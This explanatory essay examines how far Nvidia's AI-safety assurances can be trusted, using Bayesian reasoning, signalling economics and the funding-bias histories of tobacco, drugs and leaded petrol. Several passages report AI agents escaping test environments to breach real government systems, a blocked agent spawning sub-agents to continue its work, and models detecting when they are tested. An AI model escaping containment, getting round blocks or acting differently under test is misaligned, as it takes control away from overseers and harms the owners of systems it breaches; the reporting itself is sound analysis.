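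No lab could have met that condition with the full platform, because Boitano's claim concerns a time before all of it was available. Nvidia had previewed OpenShell, the part that confines an agent, in March. Sentry, the part that monitors the agent from outside, was new in September, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026).

Nvidia's evidence to reporters was a description of how the tools work. Ali Golshan, another Nvidia executive, said they use mathematical formulas to detect workarounds, such as a blocked agent starting several "sub-agents" to continue its work. The description makes the claim plausible, but neither Nellis nor The Straits Times mentions anyone testing the platform by repeating the attack against it.

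A trial should be possible. OpenAI has published a technical report on how its agents carried out the attack, and Nvidia has agreed to buy the victim, Hugging Face, for about $13 billion, which should eventually give it Hugging Face's records too. An independent team could rebuild the test environment, run the same models many times with and without the platform, and count the escapes. It would also have to let the models attack the platform itself, since a capable agent may look for flaws in whatever contains it. It counts in Nvidia's favour that the software is open source, so outsiders can at least inspect the code.

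Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called the platform a "step in the right direction" and asked what a good security policy for it would be (Chan and D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue*). The policy matters because OpenShell can only enforce the rules it is given. An agent that needs to download code for a test must have some route to the outside, and if the lab chooses the wrong route, the software will allow it. Whether the platform would have stopped the July breach depends partly on how OpenAI would have configured it, which Nvidia cannot know.

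Anthropic is one of dozens of launch partners, but Boitano would not say whether Anthropic or OpenAI planned to use the platform to monitor training runs. If a lab adopted it, that would be some evidence that it works, since labs have their own reasons to want agents contained.

### What Nvidia tells its investors

Huang is more optimistic in interviews than his company is in its filings. In its February 2025 annual report, Nvidia warned investors that AI with unintended consequences, or with controversial effects on privacy, employment or human rights, could damage its reputation and expose it to legal liability. In more recent filings, it also warns that governments may restrict the AI models it supports.

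An executive can sign a report containing these warnings and consistently believe that extinction is nonsense, so the warnings don't show that Nvidia privately believes what Huang publicly denies. They are about harm to Nvidia, such as lost sales and court cases, not the end of humanity. Companies also list many risks in these reports, including remote ones, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they seldom attach probabilities.

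The filings are harder to reconcile with Huang's remark about hypothetical harm. Nvidia tells its shareholders about harms that have not happened because they need to know what might go wrong before they risk their money. The public has a similar need, and it can't avoid the risk by selling shares. Huang's strongest reply would be that a warning to investors doesn't prohibit anything, while a regulation based on the same guess could stop useful work. That justifies demanding more evidence before passing a law, but not ignoring every harm until it happens.

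### Assurances that nobody can test yet

The forecast about 2030 can eventually be checked, but if it comes true, that will be only weak evidence for Huang's estimate. If a listener thinks Huang's 0% and a rival estimate of 10% are equally likely to be right, the world still being here in 2031 should raise their confidence in Huang's figure only from 50% to about 53%, because that result had a probability of 100% under Huang's estimate and 90% under the rival one. The forecast also covers only one year, not the years after it.

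Huang's July forecast about jobs is easier to check, because governments count jobs. But he set no deadline, so neither he nor his critics can be shown to be wrong in any given year. His January remark that "God AI" may arrive on a "biblical" timescale also lacks a deadline, and he described such a system only loosely, as one that understands human language, biology and physics supremely well.

His conditions for the labs are also hard to check, because only the people inside a lab know whether they feel out of control, and they may have reasons to keep quiet. More than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter saying that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang rejected this, telling Klein that no one is pushing the labs to ship untested products. Two days after that interview appeared, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models, which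 gives him some support because it suggests that a lab can stop by itself. But OpenAI did so only after its agents had breached an Australian government system and tried to get into dozens of American government and university websites.

The demand to shut labs down, which sounds much stricter, would apply only if the labs said they could not contain their experiments. A lab whose agents escape can always say it will build a better container, and Nvidia now sells the hardware for one. Of these conditions, only Huang's promise to cut off unsafe customers would require Nvidia itself to give up sales.

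## How much an interested party's assurance is worth as evidence

Nobody can yet check most of what Huang has said about AI safety, so listeners have to decide how far to trust him. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, is useful here because it depends on how often the speaker would say the same thing if it were false, which a listener can at least estimate.

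### The same assurance from two speakers

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 70% chance that a product is safe. Out of 1,000 such products, 700 would be safe and 300 unsafe. The speaker knows which are which and always says "safe" when a product is safe.

A scrupulous speaker might still call 30 of the 300 unsafe products (10%) safe. The listener hears "safe" 730 times, and 700 of those statements are true, so an assurance raises the listener's belief that a product is safe from 70% to about 96%. A speaker who profits from every sale might call 270 of the unsafe products (90%) safe. The listener then hears "safe" 970 times, and an assurance raises that belief only to about 72%.

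| Share of unsafe products the speaker calls safe | Listener's belief after hearing "safe" |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 100% | 70% |

Belief in safety never falls below 70%, even if the speaker calls everything safe. A financial interest can make an assurance nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make it evidence of danger. Someone who becomes more afraid of AI because a chip seller dismissed the danger is mistaken, since the seller would probably have dismissed it whether or not it was real.

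An assurance can lower confidence if the speaker reassures people mainly when something is wrong. If half of sound banks and 90% of failing ones announced that they were sound, the announcement would lower a listener's confidence that a bank was sound from 70% to about 56%. Huang doesn't fit this pattern, because he has been giving much the same assurances all year.

The calculation doesn't depend on the speaker's motive. A sincere optimist who overlooks 90% of dangers is as uninformative as a liar who hides 90% of them, so listeners need to ask whether Huang could know that what he says is true, but not whether he believes it. The speaker in the example can tell safe products from unsafe ones, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about human extinction. An honest person who was guessing would say "safe" about as often whether or not the danger was real, so their assurance would deserve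 no more weight than the seller's.

Hearing the same assurance from more suppliers adds little evidence. If ten suppliers each had the 90% habit and made their mistakes independently, hearing "safe" from all ten would raise belief to 87%. But real suppliers share the same interest and much of the same information, so ten assurances from them may be worth hardly more than one.

### Statements against interest

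An interested party's admission of danger is much more informative than its assurance of safety. Suppose a supplier admits that a product is unsafe for only about 10% of its unsafe products, because the admission reduces sales, and mistakenly calls about 1% of its safe products unsafe. Out of the same 1,000 products, the listener hears "unsafe" 30 times when it is true and 7 times when it is false, so hearing it raises the listener's belief that a product is unsafe from 30% to about 81%. If the supplier calls all the other products safe, its assurance raises the listener's confidence in safety only from 70% to 72%.

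American courts normally exclude hearsay, but they can admit a statement from someone who is unavailable to testify if it was so contrary to that person's financial or legal interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

A statement against interest is good evidence only if the speaker really stands to lose by it and the listener doesn't already know the fact. Huang told the Senate in December that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips. This admission was against his interest, but investigators had been gathering evidence for more than a year, so it revealed less than it would have in May 2025. The Straits Times reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had called for an "emergency brake" on advanced AI. That also went against a supplier's usual interest, but a brake would do Microsoft little harm until it was used.

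### What cheap talk can convey

The percentages above are assumptions about a speaker's habits. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out which habits to expect when speakers and listeners both pursue their own aims. They studied cheap talk, meaning statements that speakers give up nothing to make and that nobody can check at the time.

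Suppose a technology's danger is a number from 0 to 100, every number is equally likely, and only the supplier knows the true one. The regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger, and the supplier wants them 10 points looser. If the regulator believed the supplier's number, the supplier would report a danger of 60 as 50. A sensible regulator would expect this and add 10, the supplier would then subtract another 10, and exact numbers would soon be useless to the regulator.

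The supplier can still be believed if its message is vaguer. Suppose it says "low" for any danger up to 70 and "high" for anything above it, and the regulator sets the strictness of its rules at the middle of the reported range, 35 or 85. When the danger is exactly 70, the supplier would like a strictness of 60, halfway between 35 and 85, so it gains nothing by switching messages. Below 70 it prefers to say "low" and above 70 "high", so both messages are honest. But if the supplier wanted rules at least 25 points looser than the regulator does, the regulator would learn nothing even from a vague message.

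Huang's claim that there is a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030 is cheap talk in this sense. It is also an exact number, and exact claims are the least credible kind of cheap talk when interests differ. A listener could at most infer from a supplier's figure that the risk is below the level at which the supplier would admit a problem, and that level might be high. Huang's charge that people who warn of doom have ulterior reasons is cheap talk too, since he loses nothing by making it and outsiders can't check those people's motives.

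Reputation can make speakers more honest even when lying carries no direct penalty, because listeners who catch them out will trust them less next time. This works for weather forecasters, who find out every day whether they were right, but it can't work if everyone would be dead by the time a forecast proved wrong.

### Claims that a listener can check

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that when buyers can verify what a seller says, the seller's silence can be as informative as a statement.

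In a hypothetical market, five companies sell software that confines AI agents. In 100 trials each, their products stop 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 escapes. Each company can publish its score or keep quiet, but it can't lie, because anyone can repeat the trials. If all five keep quiet, buyers assume that each product scores the average, 70. The companies with 80 and 90 therefore publish. The other three now average 60, so the company with 70 publishes as well. That leaves an average of 55, so the company with 60 publishes too. Buyers can then work out that the last silent company scored 50. Economists call this unravelling.

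The argument holds only if testing is cheap, buyers know that the company has a result, and they treat silence as bad news, which people in experiments often fail to do. If a company might not have run the tests, it can keep a bad score secret and be mistaken for a company that has no score.

An independent team could test Justin Boitano's claim that Nvidia's safety platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach by repeating the attack. Nvidia would have a strong incentive to publicise a success. Its silence on such a trial is only weak evidence against the claim for now, because the company may not have Hugging Face's records. If Nvidia still publishes no result once it owns Hugging Face and can supply those records, buyers will have reason to question the claim.

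### Signals that cost more when the claim is false

Some claims can't be checked in advance, but the speaker can still do something to support them. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how, using the example of job applicants. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if studying is harder for less able people, a degree can identify the able ones, even if the course taught them nothing useful. A signal like this works only if it is harder to get for people whose claim is false than for people whose claim is true.

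Suppose Nvidia promised to pay $10 billion if any agent escaped from its platform within a year. If the platform worked as Nvidia describes, the chance of an escape might be 1%, and the promise would cost $100 million on average. If it didn't work, the chance might be 50% and the average cost $5 billion. As long as the promise brought in about $1 billion of extra profit, Nvidia would want to make it only if the platform worked.

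Huang's promise to cut off a developer of unsafe AI has no such backing. He gives up nothing today by making it, and he can keep it without ever acting because he decides what counts as unsafe. Nvidia could make the promise a credible signal by writing the condition into its sales contracts and letting an outside body decide whether a customer had broken it. Cutting off a customer would currently cost Nvidia less than usual, since others are waiting for the chips, but it would still lower the value of Nvidia's shares in the labs.

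Betting on the end of the world is awkward because a pessimist who was right could never collect, so the optimist has to pay first. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet like this in 2017. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Anyone who really believes the chance is zero should be glad to make the same bet for a large sum, provided the other side can be trusted to repay it. Making the bet would show only that the optimist was sincere, but that is more than an interview shows.

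### Nvidia's grant to British researchers

In October 2026, Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million of computing time over five years. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that Nvidia will provide $50 million a year through local cloud companies for safety work on AI agents. Part of it will go to two university-led laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London, and to Imperial College London. Most will go to the wider research community, according to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026).

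The grant is weak evidence that Huang's assurances are true. Nvidia now takes in about $53 million an hour, so a year of the grant is worth roughly an hour of its revenue. More importantly, the grant costs Nvidia the same whether AI is safe or dangerous. A company could afford it and would gain goodwill from it whether or not it expected disaster. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called the grant a vote of confidence in the country's research.

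Some of the work may also help Nvidia sell chips. According to Times of Oman, BOLD studies how AI systems can learn and work alongside people, and SOFAIR looks for ways to make AI easier to develop and deploy. Imperial will work on safety engineering and robotics. The compute is meant for safety and security, but Nvidia has good commercial reasons to want all three institutions to do well.

The grant can still be useful. An hour of Nvidia's revenue is a lot of money for a university department, and academics who want to test powerful agents often can't afford the compute. If they find a flaw in how companies confine agents, others can repeat the experiment, and the source of the compute won't affect whether the flaw is real. The grant is more valuable for the evidence it may produce than for anything it reveals about Nvidia. How much evidence it produces will depend on who chooses the projects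 and whether researchers feel free to publish results Nvidia dislikes.

### Whether it is a fallacy to look at the source

A defender of Huang could say that all of this is irrelevant, since a true claim is still true when a chip seller makes it. Logic textbooks warn against rejecting a claim because of who made it.

The textbooks are right that a speaker's financial interest does not affect whether an argument is sound. Anyone can examine Huang's argument that cars became safer as the technology advanced. Its strength depends on whether AI accidents are like car accidents, and his shares are irrelevant. They are also irrelevant to his point that hospitals still employ radiologists, which anyone can confirm.

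Testimony is different because the listener has to rely on the speaker. Huang gives no calculation when he puts the chance of the world ending at zero, and outsiders have to take his word that Nvidia spends 80% of its effort on verification. Lawyers in court can legitimately question a witness about money that depends on the verdict, but it would be a fallacy for the jury to ignore a document because that witness supplied it.

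Much of what experts say mixes argument and testimony. An engineer's argument that a containment system works may be open to inspection in principle, but a senator who can't read the code has to treat it as testimony. The more technical the argument, the fewer people can evaluate it themselves, and the speaker's interest matters to everyone else.

Interest also affects which arguments people make. Huang can cite Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists and leave out forecasts in which the worriers were right. The selection can mislead even if each thing he says is true. The remedy is to hear from someone who wants to make the opposite case. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that a listener with little expertise can sometimes reach the right decision if rivals with opposed interests compete to supply verifiable facts, roughly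 as in a trial. Suppliers and labs are poor opponents because they disagree about danger but both earn more when people use more AI.

### Huang's case against the labs

Labs profit from deployment, so their assurances that a model is safe should be discounted as much as a supplier's. Their warnings are harder to judge. A lab that calls AI dangerous seems to be speaking against its interest, but Huang argues that the warnings are good for business.

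He has described two ways they could be. Axios reported that at the Goldman Sachs conference in September, he said of the talk about cybersecurity, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" He added that any seller would like customers to be hysterical enough to queue for its product. In July he told Axios that some companies hoped for government regulations "to their advantage". A rich lab, for instance, could comply with strict licensing more easily than a new competitor. He also told Ezra Klein, according to Dina, that it was new to him for company heads to seek exemptions from antitrust and liability rules so that they could slow down. Companies that agree to slow down together may also be agreeing not to compete, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

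Other sceptics think the labs exaggerate the danger to make their products seem all-powerful, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes. This motive could be especially strong for Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

If Huang is right, warnings from labs are weak evidence of danger. Suppose a lab would warn the public in 90% of cases where its technology was dangerous and, because warnings sell, in 60% of cases where it wasn't. A listener who thought danger was 30% likely before hearing a warning should raise that to only about 39%. But a profitable warning is not evidence that the technology is safe, just as Huang's own assurances are not evidence that it is dangerous.

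So the dispute depends on whether the warnings pay, which varies from one warning to the next. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents in taking over the internet within six to 12 months. Huang's theory fits this remark fairly well because, whatever Amodei intended, it also advertises how powerful AI is becoming, and a worried company might respond by buying the best AI defence it can find.

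The theory fits much less well when a lab admits that it has lost control of its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations. The announcements show customers that the models are capable, but also that the companies failed to contain them, which gives a bank, for example, a reason not to run them on its network. The labs may have had little choice about admitting the breaches, since the owners of those systems could have exposed them. That makes the announcements weaker evidence of the labs' candour, but it doesn't cast doubt on the breaches themselves.

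### Warnings to investors

Anthropic repeated its warnings to people it wanted to buy its shares. In its 26 October filing for a public share sale, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing of SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic also says its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

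The law requires a company to tell investors about risks before it sells them shares, so this disclosure may not be the statement against interest it appears to be. The company could be sued for leaving out a serious risk but loses little by including a remote one. A cautious lawyer might therefore list extinction whether or not anyone at the company expected it. Ortutay also points out that Anthropic presents its share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI, which makes those dangers part of its case to investors.

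The filing is evidence against the simplest version of Huang's charge, that the labs frighten customers and politicians while telling investors that all is well. It can't establish whether Anthropic's leaders are right, or even how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### Employees who resigned or signed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He said his warning was not a marketing stunt. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested.

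Giving up the shares is a costly signal of the kind Spence described. It would make little sense for someone who thought AI was safe and Anthropic was about to become very valuable, and more sense for someone who expected a disaster. Researchers who left Google over safety had worked there for years and had presumably kept their shares, as Mills notes. But Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI. His announcement also got more than 115 million views, and attention is a secondary interest too.

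The sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence that he is right, because sincere people can be wrong about the future. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, and that he feared what competitive pressure would lead to. That fear is a forecast, like Huang's. But he also said that models now detect when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. Other researchers can check that claim without relying on his sincerity.

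Some of the people who agreed with Coxon had more to lose. Fortune reported that two current Anthropic employees supported his post. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. He said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. It is difficult to see how saying that helps to sell a security product. If a sceptic counts even this as marketing, on the grounds that Anthropic's reputation rests on its candour, then every possible statement counts as marketing and no evidence could change the sceptic's conclusion.

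The employees' letter that Klein put to Huang is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Its organisers published it in July as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask for a pause. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies officially endorsed it, so an employee of either lab risked very little by signing.

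The request also fits the labs' commercial interests. A lab that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but if every lab slows down together, the leaders may keep their lead. Huang could fairly say that a leading lab would want this rule. But a lab head who wanted to prevent a catastrophe without ruining the company would ask for the same thing, so the letter is weak evidence for either explanation over the other.

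Some signers went further in comments made in a personal capacity. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that, to survive, people must coordinate to slow it down. It seems unlikely that hundreds of engineers, many of whom have nothing to do with sales, are all pretending. The number of signatures is weaker evidence that they are right than that they are sincere, because people who work together, read the same things and spend their days watching models improve could more easily share a mistake.

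### Scientists outside the companies

Huang's explanation is weakest for people who sell nothing. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he has no product to promote or licence to win. He may still own shares he earned there, so a listener would want to know what he owns. But if he owns shares in AI companies, his warnings are more likely to lower their value than raise it, unless Huang is right that fear sells. Huang responded to Hinton's 10% estimate by criticising its scientific basis, which is the right way to challenge a claim from someone without an obvious financial motive.

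Experts without a financial interest in the answer still disagree about AI's dangers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, and that drastic measures against superintelligence could do more harm than good. They don't run a chip company, and Hinton doesn't run a security business. All three have reputations tied to their views, and any of them may be wrong, but a listener can't explain their disagreement by asking who profits.

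Outsiders also know less about the newest models than the people who build them. Coxon could describe what he saw at work every day, while a professor usually has to wait until a lab releases a model or publishes a report. The people with the best information therefore tend to have the largest financial interest, and people without that interest need access that the labs can refuse.

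## What other industries show about money and safety findings

Money's effect on safety findings is easier to measure in tobacco and medicine than in AI, because many researchers in those fields have studied the same question with different funders. Studies funded by an interested party tend to reach conclusions that favour it, a pattern researchers call the funding effect. The effect is very large in some fields and hard to detect in others.

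### Reviews of passive smoking

*Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing who had written it. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

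Passive smoking damages health, but 39 of the 106 reviews concluded that it doesn't, and authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those 39. After Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, peer review, topic and year, affiliation was the only factor that predicted this conclusion. The odds ratio was 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). If an unaffiliated author had a 10% chance of finding no harm, a similar affiliated author would have a chance of about 91%, or about 65% at the bottom of the interval. Readers who knew an author's affiliation could nearly predict the conclusion, so they learned very little from it about the effects of passive smoking.

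The study can't show that money changed anyone's mind, because tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. Readers should discount the industry-linked reviews in either case. But authors with no known tie to the industry wrote ten of the mistaken reviews, so people also make such mistakes without being paid.

### Trials of drugs and medical devices

Clinical trials leave less room for judgment than review articles, and the funding effect is smaller in them. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. (Cochrane is an international organisation that reviews medical evidence.) The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

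Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent studies to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies were favourable on each measure, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would report that the product worked and 67 would draw a favourable conclusion.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. A company's safety test can therefore look rigorous and still be biased in ways that a checklist misses.

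The review has much less evidence on whether sponsors play down harm. Only four papers compared findings on side effects, and their combined result was too uncertain to show a difference in either direction. Most of the drug evidence is about whether products work, which seriously limits how far it can be applied to safety assurances.

### Why the effect sometimes disappears

Some research on statins, which lower cholesterol, seems to show that funding has a very large effect on findings, and some seems to show no effect. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) studied 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug, 95 of them funded by industry. Among those 95, the odds of a result favouring the drug under test were about 20 times higher if its maker had funded the trial, and the odds of a favourable conclusion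 were about 35 times higher.

In *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, Naci, Dias and Ades (2014) combined 183 trials of how much statins lowered LDL ("bad") cholesterol, 146 of them sponsored by industry. When they compared the same drugs at the same doses, the results of sponsored trials differed from the others by an average of only 1.77 milligrams per decilitre. The uncertainty range was from about 11 in one direction to 8 in the other, so the analysis could have missed a modest bias.

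Both findings can be right. Suppose a company compares a high dose of its own statin with a low dose of a rival's, and its drug lowers cholesterol by 60 points while the rival's lowers it by 40. An independent laboratory would get the same two numbers, so Naci and colleagues would find no bias, but Bero and colleagues would count the result as favoring the sponsor. The sponsor's drug could also win because it is better. AstraZeneca paid for all the direct trials of its new statin against Pfizer's older one, and a company has good reason to fund a fair trial that it expects to win.

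Statins may be an unusually favourable case for industry-funded research. Laboratories measure cholesterol, doctors already know that higher doses lower it more, and rival companies test one another's products. Naci and colleagues could not compare industry-funded trials with other trials on deaths, because industry had paid for almost all the trials that counted them.

Tamar Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same pairs of drugs but had different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its maker funded the trial. For example, ScienceBlog reported that Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three others. Three trials are too few to prove much by themselves, but Oostrom's full analysis began with 509 trials.

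*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that industry-funded animal studies reported smaller benefits from the drugs than other animal studies did. This may be because an overoptimistic animal study could lead a company to waste money on human trials. The industry-funded studies still drew favourable conclusions slightly more often, in 18 of 19 cases against 21 of 28 for the others.

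### How the effect arises without fraud

Funding can bias a study's results even if nobody invents data. Lundh's team listed the ways a sponsor can influence a study, which range from how researchers frame the question to how they present the findings, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017).

A sponsor can influence research by funding some questions and ignoring others. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how the American tobacco industry's research council spent most of its money on work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The council preferred to fund the basic science of cancer, or research into other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. Much of this was good science. Similarly, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study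 of food-industry projects, which found that 40% concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food. Nvidia's gift of computing time to British researchers could have a milder effect of this kind, because it helps people who want to run experiments on AI agents but does little for someone studying whether governments should limit compute.

The sponsor of a drug trial can choose a convenient comparison. Most of the industry-funded trials in a 2006 overview tested a drug against a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. The results of such a trial can be correct and still leave a doctor unsure whether a competitor's drug is better.

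Selective publication can make a treatment look more effective than the evidence shows. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* compared US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records of 105 antidepressant trials with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA judged about half of the trials positive. Companies published nearly all of these but fewer than half of the rest. Ten trials that the FDA had not judged positive were reported as positive, because the articles left out unfavourable measures or changed which measure counted as the main one. For another five, the article's summary described the treatment as effective despite the results.

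| What a reader sees | Trials that look positive | Trials in view | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The FDA's files | 53 | 105 | 50% |
| Only the published trials, judged as the FDA judged them | 52 | 77 | 68% |
| The same trials after articles dropped or switched measures | 62 | 77 | 81% |
| The same trials with five favourable summaries taken at face value | 67 | 77 | 87% |

A doctor who read only the summaries would think that almost nine in ten trials had succeeded. Switching measures is close to misconduct, but the largest share of the missing failures came from companies not publishing their trials. Outsiders could count those failures because companies must register with the FDA any trial they intend to use to seek a drug's approval. An AI lab that tested a model ten times and published only the best result would leave no such record unless someone required one.

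These practices can improve. A later comparison, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found that companies report trials of newer antidepressants more openly, although the bias persists. A draft of Oostrom's paper suggests that pre-registration, in which researchers announce a trial and its main measure before it begins, may overcome the sponsor's advantage.

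Finally, a sponsor can hire people who already agree with it. Suppose three of ten scientists sincerely doubt that a product is harmful. A company pays those three, so each has time to write four articles while the other seven write one each. Twelve of the 19 articles then find no harm, although most of the scientists believe there is some and none of them has lied or changed their mind. Tobacco lawyers looked for sympathetic scientists, according to Abdalla and Abdalla.

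### Lead in petrol

The history of leaded petrol shows how these habits can shape a whole field. Tetraethyl lead reduced knock, a fault in high-compression engines. Its makers, much like Nvidia, sold an ingredient and earned more as people used more of the final product.

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1922. Workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, soon fell ill, and *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* records that 80% of those affected had convulsions and five died. The industry blamed workers for not following good practice.

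In April 1925, a month before a federal hearing on the lead additive in petrol, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed the danger to the public (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). People already knew that the concentrated additive could kill workers, but they didn't know how much lead from exhaust would reach everyone else or what it would do to them. The additive's makers paused production only briefly.

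Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, two officials who drafted the first American health rule on leaded petrol, report that the lead industry became the main funder of research on lead and health and could stop scientists from publishing without its approval (*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, 2009). The great majority of studies until the early 1970s favoured the industry, so an official who judged by the number of papers on each side would have concluded that leaded petrol was safe.

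Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, showed how much lead had built up in the environment and in people's bodies. The lead industry spent heavily on challenging his work. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded around 1970, thought Patterson was probably right but chose not to rely on him. His findings were hard to connect to specific amounts of lead in petrol, and the EPA feared that its whole rule on leaded petrol could be overturned if one scientist was discredited. It also set aside a National Academy of Sciences report because several contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries.

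When the EPA proposed limits on lead in petrol in 1972, the industry replied that nobody had documented a link to lead in children's blood, and warned that the rule would endanger as many as 50 refineries. A lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job. The EPA put out an open request to scientists for evidence and learned that children were taking in lead from dirt and dust near roads. It had concluded that the law let it act without irrefutable proof of harm, and issued the rule in December 1973.

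Ethyl Corporation, a maker of the additive, sued. Three appeal judges set the rule aside in January 1975, but the full court upheld it in March 1976, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Only one small, old refinery closed, purportedly because of the rule. Between the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of American children aged one to five with high blood lead fell by 98%. Less lead in paint and food helped, but blood lead fell in step with the amount of lead in petrol.

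Bridbord and Hanson have a stake in this story too, because the rule was the great success of their early careers. Readers have to take their word for what happened in private meetings, but not for the court rulings and blood tests.

While petrol contained lead, nearly every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level that later counted as high. Researchers therefore had almost no children with low levels for comparison, and they could identify the harm from small amounts only after the phase-out had begun. The effects of any technology that reaches everyone can be hard to detect for the same reason, and this could happen with AI's slower effects, such as those on how people learn.

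### Where the comparison with chips fails

In 1925, Huang's standard of regulating only actual harm would have protected refinery workers, who were already dying, but not the public, whose poisoning had only been predicted. Protecting the public would have required evidence of harm, and the industry was in the best position to prevent that evidence from being produced.

But the comparison with AI is limited, because no instrument measures the chance that AI will escape human control. Anyone with the right instrument can measure lead, so Patterson and the EPA could settle much of the argument about it with samples of blood, air and dust.

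Lead also served essentially one purpose in petrol, and refiners had other ways to achieve it. Chips are used for fraud detection, drug research and thousands of other things, so society would lose far more from a general limit on chips than from one on lead. This is a good reason to aim rules at particular dangerous uses, though it doesn't show that those uses are safe.

AI companies have also behaved differently from the lead industry, which paid for most of the research and denied the danger. Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from labs that profit from it, and Nvidia can't stop them from publishing.

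People remember leaded petrol partly because the warnings about it proved right. They are less likely to remember products that critics feared but that turned out to be harmless. The lead case shows that an industry can fend off warnings of harm for half a century, but not how often suppliers are wrong when they say a product is safe.

### The evidence on AI itself

Research so far has documented AI companies' connections more than the effect of those connections on safety findings. Abdalla and Abdalla checked the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities, using information available by 2020. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received awards or grants from large technology companies. Google had funded 44 professors and Nvidia nine.

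The study couldn't establish the funding of another 118 professors. If none of them had taken company money, the overall share would be 29%, and if all of them had, it would be 73%. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of the 33 with known funding (58%) had received company money. The figure for all AI professors was also 58%, so the study gives no sign that companies singled out the people most likely to criticise them.

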